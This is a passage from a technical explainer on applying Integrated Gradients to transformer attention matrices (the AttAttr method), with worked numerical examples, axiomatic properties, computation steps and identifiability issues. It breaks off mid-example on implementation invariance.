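# Integrated Gradients on attention matrices and other internal activations of transformers

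## Attention weights and Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network. It gives each input variable a number, its attribution, that measures how much the variable contributed to the output compared with a reference input, the baseline. IG computes this number by moving the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and adding up the gradients of the output along the way. Its inventors used it on the pixels of images and the word vectors of sentences. Other researchers have since used it on values computed partway through a network, including the attention matrices of transformers.

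An attention matrix shows how strongly each word draws on every other word, but not how important each word is, so Integrated Gradients is still useful. People have often mistaken attention weights for importance, and the arithmetic of a single layer shows why the two differ.

### One transformer layer

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer updates these vectors. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give the standard equations. Let Z be the table of token vectors at the start of the layer, with one row per token. An attention head multiplies Z by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into tables Q, K and V, the head computes

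A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, a score for how well the two match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total for its row, so the entries in each row of A are non-negative and sum to one. A is the attention matrix, and its entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight with which token i reads from token j.

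The head's output is the product AV. Its row i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, an average of the value vectors weighted by row i of the attention matrix. A layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own Q, K, V and A. The layer concatenates their outputs, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds the product to the layer's input vectors. Each token therefore has a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, to which every block adds its output. After attention, a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately and adds its output to the stream.

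The remaining component, layer normalisation, shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Eggen and colleagues describe the original transformer's arrangement, which normalises after each attention or MLP block. Many later language models normalise the input to each block instead.

### Why a large weight need not matter

Each token's contribution to the sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. If a token attends to a comma with weight 0.9 and a noun with weight 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5, the comma contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the noun one of length 0.5. The noun contributes more despite its smaller weight. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares several explanation methods, lists a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the length of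 the transformed vectors.

Even the corrected quantity covers only what happens inside the head. Later layers may make no use of the head's output, cancel it, or use it in a way that lowers the model output being explained. Attention weights lie between zero and one, so they cannot represent this negative effect. Information also reaches the model's output without passing through a given attention matrix, because the residual stream carries each token's vector forward. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, made a similar point about recurrent networks with attention, where an input word can also affect the output through the network's memory.

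In 2019, researchers began to dispute how much this matters in practice. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Most of the models used a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention weights measure importance, the weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance do, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

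They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradient-based importance was 0.37. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that transforms each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from mixing information between words before attention is applied, which transformers also do a great deal.

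For the other test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly unchanged, and often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Exceptions included hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, where a few words determine the classification and changing the weights did change the prediction.

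Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights at least rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer itself. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. For their hierarchical recurrent models on four datasets, in 84 to 90 per cent of test documents, neither removing the largest weight nor removing a random one changed the class. They then removed weights one by one, in different orders, until the class changed. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight required fewer removals than ordering by the weight itself for more than half of the documents. Ordering by the product of gradient and weight often did slightly better still.

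That last result is probably the most useful one here, because it suggests that attention weights are more informative when one also considers how the output responds to them. But it comes only from the final attention layer of text classifiers, and Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention could behave differently.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substitute weights, which Jain and Wallace had picked separately for each text without requiring that any trained model could produce them. A model's attention component and its other layers train together, so detaching the weights breaks the link being studied. Some of the datasets were also poor tests. On AG News, forcing the weights to be uniform lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification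 accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights added little to the model's performance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They partly succeeded. On IMDB, one such model kept an F1 of 0.906 with weights that differed substantially from the originals. To test whether these adversarial weights were as good as the originals, they used each set as fixed word weights in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDB, that network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. One of the four datasets, on types of anaemia, showed no such gap. Trained attention weights therefore seem to carry information about which words matter, even where other weights would have produced the same prediction.

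Much of the remaining disagreement is over what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which a person finds convincing, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They consider attention defensible as *an* explanation in the plausible sense but urge caution about treating it as faithful. Attribution needs a faithful explanation, because knowing that a connection looks sensible does little to show how the output would change without it.

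*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites the view that the value of attention as explanation depends heavily on the task, and Eggen and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that it "remains contested". Their own method uses attention weights but multiplies them by gradients rather than relying on them alone.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the natural first candidate for an attribution, because it measures how fast the output changes as one variable changes. In a linear model, coefficient times value gives each variable's exact contribution, and gradient times value carries the same idea over to a network. It fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable,

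f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. Between 0 and 1 the function equals x, so its slope is 1. Beyond 1 it stays at 1 and its slope is 0. Take x = 0 as the baseline and x = 2 as the input. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and x is the only variable that could have raised it, yet the gradient at 2 is zero and so is gradient times value.

IG avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from the baseline. For a network with output F, input x and baseline x′, the attribution to variable i is

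IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) gives the straight path from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1). At each point on the path, every variable has covered the same fraction of its distance. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the total change in the variable. In the example, the change is 2 and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and IG gives 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. A program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and the number of points needed varies with the network.

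The gradient-times-weight ranking that Serrano and Smith tried has the same weakness as the plain gradient because it uses the slope only at the actual attention weights. If the output has levelled off there, an important connection scores near zero.

The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a near-zero output. For images they use a black image, and for text they replace each word's embedding (the vector that represents the word) with zeros. They concede that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text model, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector represents the extreme case of an unimportant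 word. This argument is specific to word embeddings and does not obviously apply to anything else one might set to zero.

### What the method guarantees

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by properties that any attribution method should have, because they doubted that experiments could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. The most important property for later sections is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

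The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left, which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term of the sum becomes IGᵢ(x). So the attributions sum to the difference in output.

This requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the path, and a network that is smooth almost everywhere can still fail the condition. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight path runs along the line x₁ = x₂, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so IG is undefined.

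Sensitivity has two parts. Part (a) requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one variable and give different outputs, that variable gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails part (a) in the example above. Part (b) requires that a variable the function does not depend on gets zero attribution. IG satisfies (b) because the gradient for such a variable is zero all along the path. It satisfies (a) because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every variable that does not change, so the one that does change gets the whole difference in output. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that this step relies on the form of IG, and that a method can be complete without satisfying (a).

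Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. IG meets this requirement because gradients depend only on the function. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail it because they pass finite differences backward through the layers instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences.

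None of this determines how to divide credit between variables that act jointly. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the variables could change, gives each of them ½. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one.

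"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that IG was the only method of its kind to satisfy the paper's requirements, and later work had to repair that claim. The paper first used a theorem about sharing the costs of a project to show that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, sensitivity (b) and linearity. (Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.) It then argued that IG is the only path method that treats interchangeable variables alike.

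Lundstrom and colleagues found that the cost-sharing theorem assumes costs never fall as demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall as an input grows. Without that assumption, paths on which a variable reverses direction also satisfy the conditions, although the claim, as they read it, had excluded them. They restored the first step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as variables move from the baseline toward the input. The remaining methods average over paths on which no variable reverses direction.

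Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second step. The symmetry condition applies only when two interchangeable variables have equal values at both ends of the path, so a method could use the straight line in those cases and a different path in others, and still satisfy it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap by also requiring that attributions stay the same when a variable changes units, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They also proved several other characterisations, each with its own list of axioms. IG's uniqueness therefore depends on accepting one of these lists, whereas the proof of completeness doesn't rely on them.

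### A variable inside the network

All of these statements concern a function and its inputs, but an attention matrix is not an input. The network computes it from the token vectors, and in the same layer computes the value vectors that the matrix multiplies. Lundstrom and colleagues write such a network as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H is the part up to the chosen layer and G is the rest. One can change x and let the network recompute the internal values, or change the internal values directly and treat them as inputs to G.

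An attention weight's IG attribution depends on whether the value it multiplies also changes along the path. For example, a weight a = 0.5 and a value v = 4 have a product of 2. With zero as the baseline for both, IG attributes 1 to each if they grow together along the path. If only the attention matrix is interpolated, v stays at 4 and a gets the full 2.

The guarantees of Integrated Gradients are also harder to interpret for attention weights. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same outputs from the same inputs, but an attention matrix is part of the implementation. A row of zeros is a convenient baseline, but softmax cannot produce one. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights detached from the model that computes them applies to every point between that row and the actual attention row.

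## Integrating over an attention matrix: definition and computation

AttAttr, short for self-attention attribution, treats the attention matrices of one layer as if they were the network's input and applies Integrated Gradients to them, starting from matrices of zeros. Softmax cannot produce a row of zeros, but a program can replace its output with one. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Self-Attention Attribution* on BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and that researchers fine-tune for tasks such as classification.

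Hao and colleagues wanted to show which words a model combines. Ordinary IG can't show this directly because it scores each word separately. Each entry of an attention matrix belongs to a pair of tokens, so its IG score measures how much one token's attention to the other contributed to the output.

### The formula

For a fixed text and a chosen layer, the model's output is a function F(A) of that layer's attention matrices. Here A stands for the whole stack, with one matrix A_h for each head h. The scores for head h are

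Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This is the IG formula with a baseline of zero, so the change in each variable is simply its actual value. At α = 0 no token in the layer reads from any token, itself included, and at α = 1 the layer works as usual.

∂F(αA)/∂A_h means the gradient of F evaluated at the scaled matrices αA. If the code instead differentiates through the multiplication by α, the gradient at every point gains an extra factor of α. For a linear F, this error would roughly halve the scores.

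The formula becomes easier to read for a single entry. Within one head, token i's output is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, so the derivative of F with respect to Aᵢⱼ is gᵢ · vⱼ, where gᵢ is the gradient of F with respect to token i's output from that head. The value vector vⱼ stays the same all along the path and comes out of the integral:

score for (i, j) = Aᵢⱼ × (ḡᵢ · vⱼ)

where ḡᵢ is the average of gᵢ along the path. The score therefore combines the attention weight, the value vector that the weight multiplies, and the direction in which token i's output would have to move to raise F.

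In the earlier example, a token attends to a comma with weight 0.9 and to a noun with weight 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. Suppose ḡᵢ has length 2 and points in the same direction as the comma's value vector and exactly opposite to the noun's. The comma's connection then scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18 and the noun's scores −(0.1 × 5 × 2) = −1, so the connection with the smaller weight has the larger effect in magnitude.

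Hao and colleagues show a similar contrast in one head of a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a pair the model classified as a contradiction, the attention weights involving [SEP], which separates the sentences, were large but their attribution scores were small. Connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the highest scores.

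### The computation, step by step

With m points, the sum that stands in for the integral is

Attr_h(A) ≈ (A_h / m) ⊙ Σₖ ∂F((k/m)A)/∂A_h, with k running from 1 to m

For one text and one layer, the computation goes as follows.

1. Run the model normally and store the layer's attention matrices A, together with the token vectors that enter the layer.
2. Multiply every entry of A by k/m, starting with k = 1.
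3. Run the layer again from the stored token vectors, but use (k/m)A in place of the softmax's output.
4. Run all the later layers on the result, and read off the output to explain, such as the probability of the correct class.
5. Backpropagate from that output to the scaled matrices, which gives one gradient for every entry in every head.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the remaining values of k, average the gradients, and multiply the average by A entry by entry.

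The final multiplication uses the original attention matrices, not the scaled ones, so a weight of exactly zero always scores zero, whatever its gradient. This includes the weights on masked positions, such as padding tokens and the later tokens that a language model is not allowed to see.

BERT-base has 12 layers, with 12 heads in each. A text of 128 tokens gives these sizes for one layer with m = 20:

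| Quantity | Shape | BERT-base, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors entering the layer | tokens × width | 128 × 768 |
| Value vectors | heads × tokens × head width | 12 × 128 × 64 |
| Attention matrices A | heads × tokens × tokens | 12 × 128 × 128 |
| All scaled copies of A | steps × heads × tokens × tokens | 20 × 12 × 128 × 128 |
| Average gradient | heads × tokens × tokens | 12 × 128 × 128 |
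| Attribution scores | heads × tokens × tokens | 12 × 128 × 128 |

The scores for one layer thus come to 196,608 numbers. The m points are independent, so a program can process them in one batch if memory allows. Long texts need more memory because the matrices grow with the square of the number of tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the scaled copies for one layer of this size would hold about a billion numbers.

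Hao and colleagues set m to 20, which they found works well. Scoring all 12 layers then takes 240 forward and backward passes, though each forward pass can start at the layer being scored.

Their sum samples the right-hand end of each interval, so it includes the gradient at the model's real attention (k = m) but never the gradient at zero attention. This affects the score when the gradient changes steadily along the path. For example, if the output is the square of a single weight and that weight equals 1, the exact score is 1. Twenty right-hand points give 1.05, twenty left-hand points give 0.95, and twenty midpoints give 1. Two programs that implement AttAttr with 20 steps can therefore return slightly different scores, so anyone comparing them needs to know which points they use.

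### What stays fixed and what changes

The token vectors entering the layer and the value vectors computed from them keep their actual values along the whole path, so each head's output AV scales in proportion to α. If all heads are scaled together, the attention block's contribution to the residual stream also grows in proportion to α, from zero to its normal value, apart from any bias term in the block's output projection.

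The residual stream carries the incoming vectors past the block unscaled. BERT adds the block's output to them and normalises the sum, so the effect on the output stops being proportional to α within the same layer.

Scaling a layer's attention matrices changes the vectors its MLP receives, and every later layer then computes new queries, keys, values and attention matrices from what reaches it. A connection in layer 3 can therefore get a high score because it supplies information that makes a head in layer 7 attend to the right word. AttAttr credits the layer 3 connection with this entire effect. Layer 7 is scored along a separate path, on which layer 3 runs normally and only layer 7's matrices are scaled.

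The gradient does not pass through the chosen layer's queries, keys or softmax. AttAttr takes the attention pattern as given and measures how the model used it, so the scores do not explain why the model attended as it did. Suppose a head reads from "refund" only because the word "cancelled" elsewhere in the text has altered the query. That layer's scores attribute the effect to the connection to "refund" and do not show that "cancelled" caused the head to attend there. Scores for earlier layers may capture this influence, because the chosen layer's softmax is computed normally when the integration path varies an earlier layer's attention.

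Bypassing the softmax also removes the constraint that a token attending more to one word must attend less to others. Along AttAttr's path, the weights in a row sum to α and grow together, and each partial derivative is taken with the other weights held fixed. A positive score therefore does not mean that the model would have done better by attending more to that word, because the extra weight would have had to come from other entries in the row.

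*Bert SQUAD Interpret2*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, produces tables of the same shape by a quite different calculation. It scores BERT's attention matrices by conductance, the share of an input-level IG attribution that flows through an internal unit. The model answers questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. The path starts at a text in which padding tokens replace the words of the question and passage, and interpolates the word embeddings towards the real text. The network recomputes its attention matrices at each point, so every row still sums to one, and the value vectors also change along the path.

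In the tutorial's example, the last layer's raw weights are concentrated on [SEP] and on each token's attention to itself, while the conductance scores mostly are not. This resembles the AttAttr example, but the two methods can disagree completely about a given connection. If a head always attends to the previous token with weight 1, whatever the words are, its weights never change along Captum's path, so their conductance is zero. AttAttr scales the same weights up from zero and can give them a large score. Finding out what the connection carries requires AttAttr's path, while conductance suits questions about how changes in the text act through changes in attention.

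### One head or all heads at once

Hao and colleagues put the whole stack of matrices inside F(αA), so all heads in the layer scale together and one backward pass at each point gives the gradients for every head. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, write the AttAttr formula with αA_h for a single head and say that Hao and colleagues scale one head at a time while the others stay unchanged. That doesn't match the formula Hao and colleagues printed, but it is a coherent method. It needs a separate path for each head, so with 20 steps, a layer of 12 heads takes 240 evaluations instead of 20.

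The two variants agree when the heads contribute independently to the output. They can differ sharply when the heads interact, as two small functions show. Let a and b be attention weights in two different heads, both with an actual value of 1.

- If the output is a × b, each head is useless without the other. Scaling both together gives each a score of ½. Scaling one while the other stays at 1 gives each a score of 1.
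- If the output is a + b but cannot rise above 1, either head is enough alone. Scaling both together again gives each ½, because the output rises for the first half of the path and then stays level. Scaling one at a time gives each a score of 0, because the other head has already brought the output to its maximum.

The second case is more worrying in practice. A user of the one-head variant could conclude that neither head matters and remove both, which would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The all-heads variant avoids this error, but it gives a score of ½ even though removing one head alone does not change the output. Any report of AttAttr scores should therefore state the variant used.

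The difference mattered to Ouyang and colleagues, whose model detects when a person wearing sensor-equipped glasses switches from one task to another, because they wanted to measure every score from the same neutral output. When one head is scaled at a time, the output at the start of the path depends on the other heads, so it varies from head to head. In the formula of Hao and colleagues, by contrast, all the heads of a layer share the same starting output for a given text.

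Their other objection, which applies to both variants, is that the residual stream still carries information past the layer when attention is zero. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with both problems by using a model with a single attention head and removing the connection that carries the input around it. With only one head, the two variants are identical. This solution works when training a small new model, but it doesn't help with an existing transformer.

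### From scores to heads and trees

Each layer has twelve matrices of 128 × 128 entries, which are too many to inspect, so Hao and colleagues condense them in several ways. The simplest is to add the matrices of a layer's heads entry by entry, which gives one table of token pairs per layer. Opposing effects cancel in this sum. If the connection between two words scores 0.2 in one head and −0.2 in another, the table entry is zero, as if neither head had used that pair.

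To rank heads, they take the largest entry in each head's score matrix and average it over texts:

I_h = average over texts of max(Attr_h(A))

They computed this importance on 200 held-out examples, with the probability of the correct label as the output. Taking the maximum scores each head by its single strongest connection, so a head with one entry of 0.3 outranks a head with ten entries of 0.1, although the second head's positive scores add up to more than three times as much. A head that strongly lowers the probability of the correct answer ranks near the bottom, alongside heads that do nothing. This ranking is reasonable for choosing heads to prune, since both kinds look dispensable, but less so for describing what each head does.

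Hao and colleagues compared the measure with an older one from Michel and colleagues, which multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the loss, sums the products for each head, and averages the absolute values of the sums. The older measure uses one gradient, taken at the model's actual attention, while AttAttr uses 20. The older measure also ranks heads by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful.

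The most elaborate summary is a diagram of how information moves from the words to the prediction. The 2020 version of the work calls it an attribution graph, and the later version an attribution tree. Each connection joins a token in one layer to a token in the layer below. The ideal set of connections maximizes the total score minus a fixed penalty per connection. Finding that set is a hard combinatorial problem, so Hao and colleagues use simpler rules.

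The method first sums the scores over heads. In each layer, it keeps only connections that score more than 0.4 times the layer's highest score. The 2020 version then builds the diagram from the top layer down, starting at [CLS], the special token whose final vector the classifier reads. Within each layer, it adds connections in order of score and skips any pair of tokens that a higher layer has already joined in either direction. It also links each token to itself in the layer below, to represent the residual stream, and leaves out [SEP] where it would be an end point.

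The threshold for the last layer is zero. The classifier receives only that layer's [CLS] vector, so only the [CLS] row of attention weights can affect the prediction, and the weights in every other row have scores of zero. Hao and colleagues found that almost all the connections between [CLS] and other tokens in this layer had positive scores, and they keep these connections.

One of Hao and colleagues' diagrams explains why BERT classified a film review as positive. Information from "seldom has a movie so closely" gathers at "has", and information from "the spirit of a man and his work" gathers at "spirit". Both then flow to "matched", the verb that joins the two phrases. Hao and colleagues note that such structures fit human intuition well. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, this makes the diagram plausible, but its faithfulness has to be tested separately.

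Because the threshold is relative to each layer's own maximum, a layer that hardly affects the prediction can supply as many candidate connections as one that largely determines it. The ban on repeated pairs favours the upper layers. If two words exchange information in layers 4 and 9, only the connection in layer 9 appears, even if the one in layer 4 has the higher score. The score matrices are therefore a better source for comparing layers or finding where a particular exchange first happens.

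## Theory: completeness and sensitivity for attention matrices

AttAttr keeps the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, but only for one layer at a time. A layer's scores add up to the difference between the model's normal output and its output with that layer's attention set to zero. The other guarantees hold less well, and a model small enough to work out by hand shows why.

### A worked example

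Take a token whose vector is a single number. The residual stream carries the value 1 past the attention block. One head reads from two tokens with attention weights a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.2, and the values it reads are v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 3. The rest of the network squares the sum:

F = (1 + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂)²

The head's output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so F = 2.4² = 5.76. With both weights at zero, only the residual is left and F = 1.

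Along AttAttr's path the head contributes 1.4α, and the slope of F with respect to the head's output is 2(1 + 1.4α). This slope rises steadily from 2 to 4.8, so its average is 3.4. The two scores are

- first connection: 0.8 × 1 × 3.4 = 2.72
- second connection: 0.2 × 3 × 3.4 = 2.04

They sum to 4.76, which equals 5.76 − 1.

Multiplying each weight by the gradient at the actual attention uses the final slope, 4.8, instead of the average. That gives 3.84 and 2.88, which sum to 6.72, more than the whole output. The ranking is the same with both methods because both connections feed the same number and so share the same slope. Rankings can change when connections feed different tokens or heads, since the slopes then differ too.

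The output at zero attention, F(0) = 1, comes from the residual stream, and AttAttr does not attribute it to anything. The residual still affects the attribution scores. If o is the head's output, F expands to 1 + 2o + o², which here is 1 + 2.8 + 1.96. The middle term comes from multiplying the residual by the head's output, and AttAttr attributes all of it to attention because the residual stays fixed along the path. If the residual also grew from zero, IG would attribute 2.4 to the residual and 3.36 to attention.

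Ouyang and colleagues objected that the residual stream stays active at zero attention. Completeness still holds, as the sum above shows, but scores become harder to compare between texts. If a second text has the same attention weights and values but a residual of 2 instead of 1, F runs from 4 to 11.56 and the two connections score 4.32 and 3.24. The first connection's score is then more than half again as high as in the first text, solely because of the residual.

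Their remedy, a single head with no residual connection around it, makes F(0) the same for every text, but it could break completeness in a model that normalises the attention output directly. Layer normalisation removes the scale of a vector, so it gives the same result for αo as for the attention output o at any α above zero. The model's output is therefore constant along the path except for a jump at α = 0. Individual attention weights can still have non-zero scores, but the scores in each row add up to zero and so miss the jump. In practice, layer normalisation includes a small constant that turns the jump into a steep rise, but 20 evenly spaced points would probably still miss it. Ouyang and colleagues' model avoids the problem by sending the attention output straight into a feed-forward network, and BERT avoids it because the residual stream keeps the input to layer normalisation away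 from zero.

### AttAttr as Integrated Gradients on head outputs

The example used only the head's output, 1.4, to find the average slope. This works in general. Let oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ be token i's output from a head. Since the value vectors stay fixed, oᵢ scales with A, and a straight path from zero attention to A is also a straight path from zero to the actual head outputs. Adding the scores in row i gives

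Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (ḡᵢ · vⱼ) = ḡᵢ · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ = ḡᵢ · oᵢ

where ḡᵢ is the average gradient of F with respect to oᵢ. The right-hand side is the total IG score of the vector oᵢ with zero as its baseline. So AttAttr is ordinary IG on head outputs, followed by a division of each output's score among the tokens that contributed to it. Connection (i, j) receives the part that belongs to Aᵢⱼvⱼ, its own term in the sum.

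In the worked example, the head's output has a score of 1.4 × 3.4 = 4.76, of which 2.72 comes from the term 0.8 and 2.04 from the term 0.6. With vectors, a term's score also depends on its direction. The score is zero if the term is at right angles to ḡᵢ, regardless of its length, and negative if the term points against ḡᵢ.

The identity also makes the computation cheaper. A program can scale the head outputs instead of the attention matrices, average the gradients with respect to those outputs, and multiply by the value vectors and attention weights once at the end. In matrix form,

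Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ (Ḡ_h V_hᵀ)

where the rows of Ḡ_h are the averages ḡᵢ for head h. For a layer with 12 heads, value vectors of length 64 and a text of 2,048 tokens, each point on the path needs about 1.6 million scaled numbers instead of 50 million. The scores are identical apart from rounding. Later layers still have to compute their own attention matrices at every point, so the saving applies only to the layer being scored.

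A head's total score therefore contains no information about its attention pattern beyond what reaches the head's output, so ranking heads by their totals doesn't require the attention matrices. The matrices matter in the second stage, where AttAttr divides the total between tokens, but that stage has less theoretical justification than the first.

### Different attention weights, same output

Add a third token with value 2 to the worked example. The rows (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) both give a head output of 1.4, so nothing later in the network can tell them apart. Their scores are

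| Attention row | Token 1 (value 1) | Token 2 (value 3) | Token 3 (value 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 2.72 | 2.04 | 0 | 4.76 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 2.38 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 4.76 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 2.04 | 0 | 2.72 | 4.76 |

The middle row is there because softmax can easily produce rows like it, but never produces an exact zero except at masked positions. Every row of the form (0.8 − s, 0.2 − s, 2s), with s between 0 and 0.2, gives the same output and the same total, but each divides that total differently.

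*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and proves that no head's weights are identifiable once the text is long enough. Let T be the table of value vectors after the output projection, with one row per token. Changing the attention matrix from A to A + Ã leaves the output unchanged whenever ÃT = 0. If value vectors have length d, at most d rows of T are linearly independent, so for a text of n tokens, each row of A can change in at least n − d independent directions without affecting the output.

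The new row must also be a valid attention row. Requiring its entries to sum to one removes at most one direction, and requiring them to be nonnegative removes none, because softmax weights are strictly positive and stay positive after a small enough step in any direction. Alternatives therefore exist whenever n exceeds d + 1. In BERT-base, d is 64, so each attention row in a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 free directions. In the toy model, d is 1, so three tokens leave one free direction, the s above. Two tokens leave none, so (0.8, 0.2) was the only valid row that could have produced its output.

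Brunner and colleagues counted alternative rows whether or not the head could produce them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative only if the head can produce it through its own computation of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected to substitute weights that no trained model would produce. The stricter definition can only reduce the number of alternatives, and a long text may have far fewer that meet it than the dimension count suggests.

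The row totals equal ḡᵢ · oᵢ, which depends on the attention weights only through the head's output, so they stay the same when different weights produce the same output. Scores for single connections can still change, and so can anything computed from them. For example, Hao and colleagues rank heads by the largest entry in each score matrix. In the table above, that entry is 2.72 for the first row and 2.38 for the second, so the head's importance changes although its output is the same.

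Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the ambiguity by discarding the part of the attention matrix that doesn't affect the output. They project each row of the matrix onto the directions that do, and call the result effective attention. In the toy model, every row in the table has the same effective attention, (0.1, 0.3, 0.2). Scoring it with the same average slope gives 0.34, 3.06 and 1.36, which again sum to 4.76.

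This split is unique but hard to interpret as a description of what the head did, because it gives the third token 1.36 even when the head's weight on that token was zero. Effective attention also need not sum to one (here it sums to 0.6) and can contain negative weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects to this and proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, whose rows remain probability distributions. Since (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) is not a probability distribution, a projection that always returns one must divide the toy total differently. There are thus at least two ways to make the split unique, and completeness does not determine which to use.

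Brunner and colleagues found that the discarded part is large in practice. On Wikipedia text of up to 128 tokens, the correlation between raw and effective attention in BERT was exactly 1 below 64 tokens and fell as texts grew longer. The strong attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared from effective attention. This agrees with the low AttAttr scores that Hao and colleagues reported for [SEP]. A very short value vector for [SEP] would explain both results, because reading from it would change little.

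Effective attention and AttAttr give different results when value vectors cancel. Suppose a head reads with weight 0.3 from each of two tokens whose values are 1 and −1. Effective attention is zero for both tokens. AttAttr gives them equal and opposite scores, which is arguably more useful, because removing either connection alone would change the output.

### The same model written in two ways

Sundararajan and colleagues defined implementation invariance for networks that produce the same output for every input. The three-token example compares attention rows for a single text, so it doesn't prove on its own that AttAttr violates the property, but it does with a small change to the value vectors.

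Many transformers add a constant bias b to every value vector. Because each attention row sums to one, this adds b to the head's output, whatever the attention weights are. We can therefore add b after the attention step instead, without changing the model's output or any attention matrix on any text.

In the original toy model, subtract 1 from both values, which leaves 0 and 2, and add 1 to the constant outside the head:

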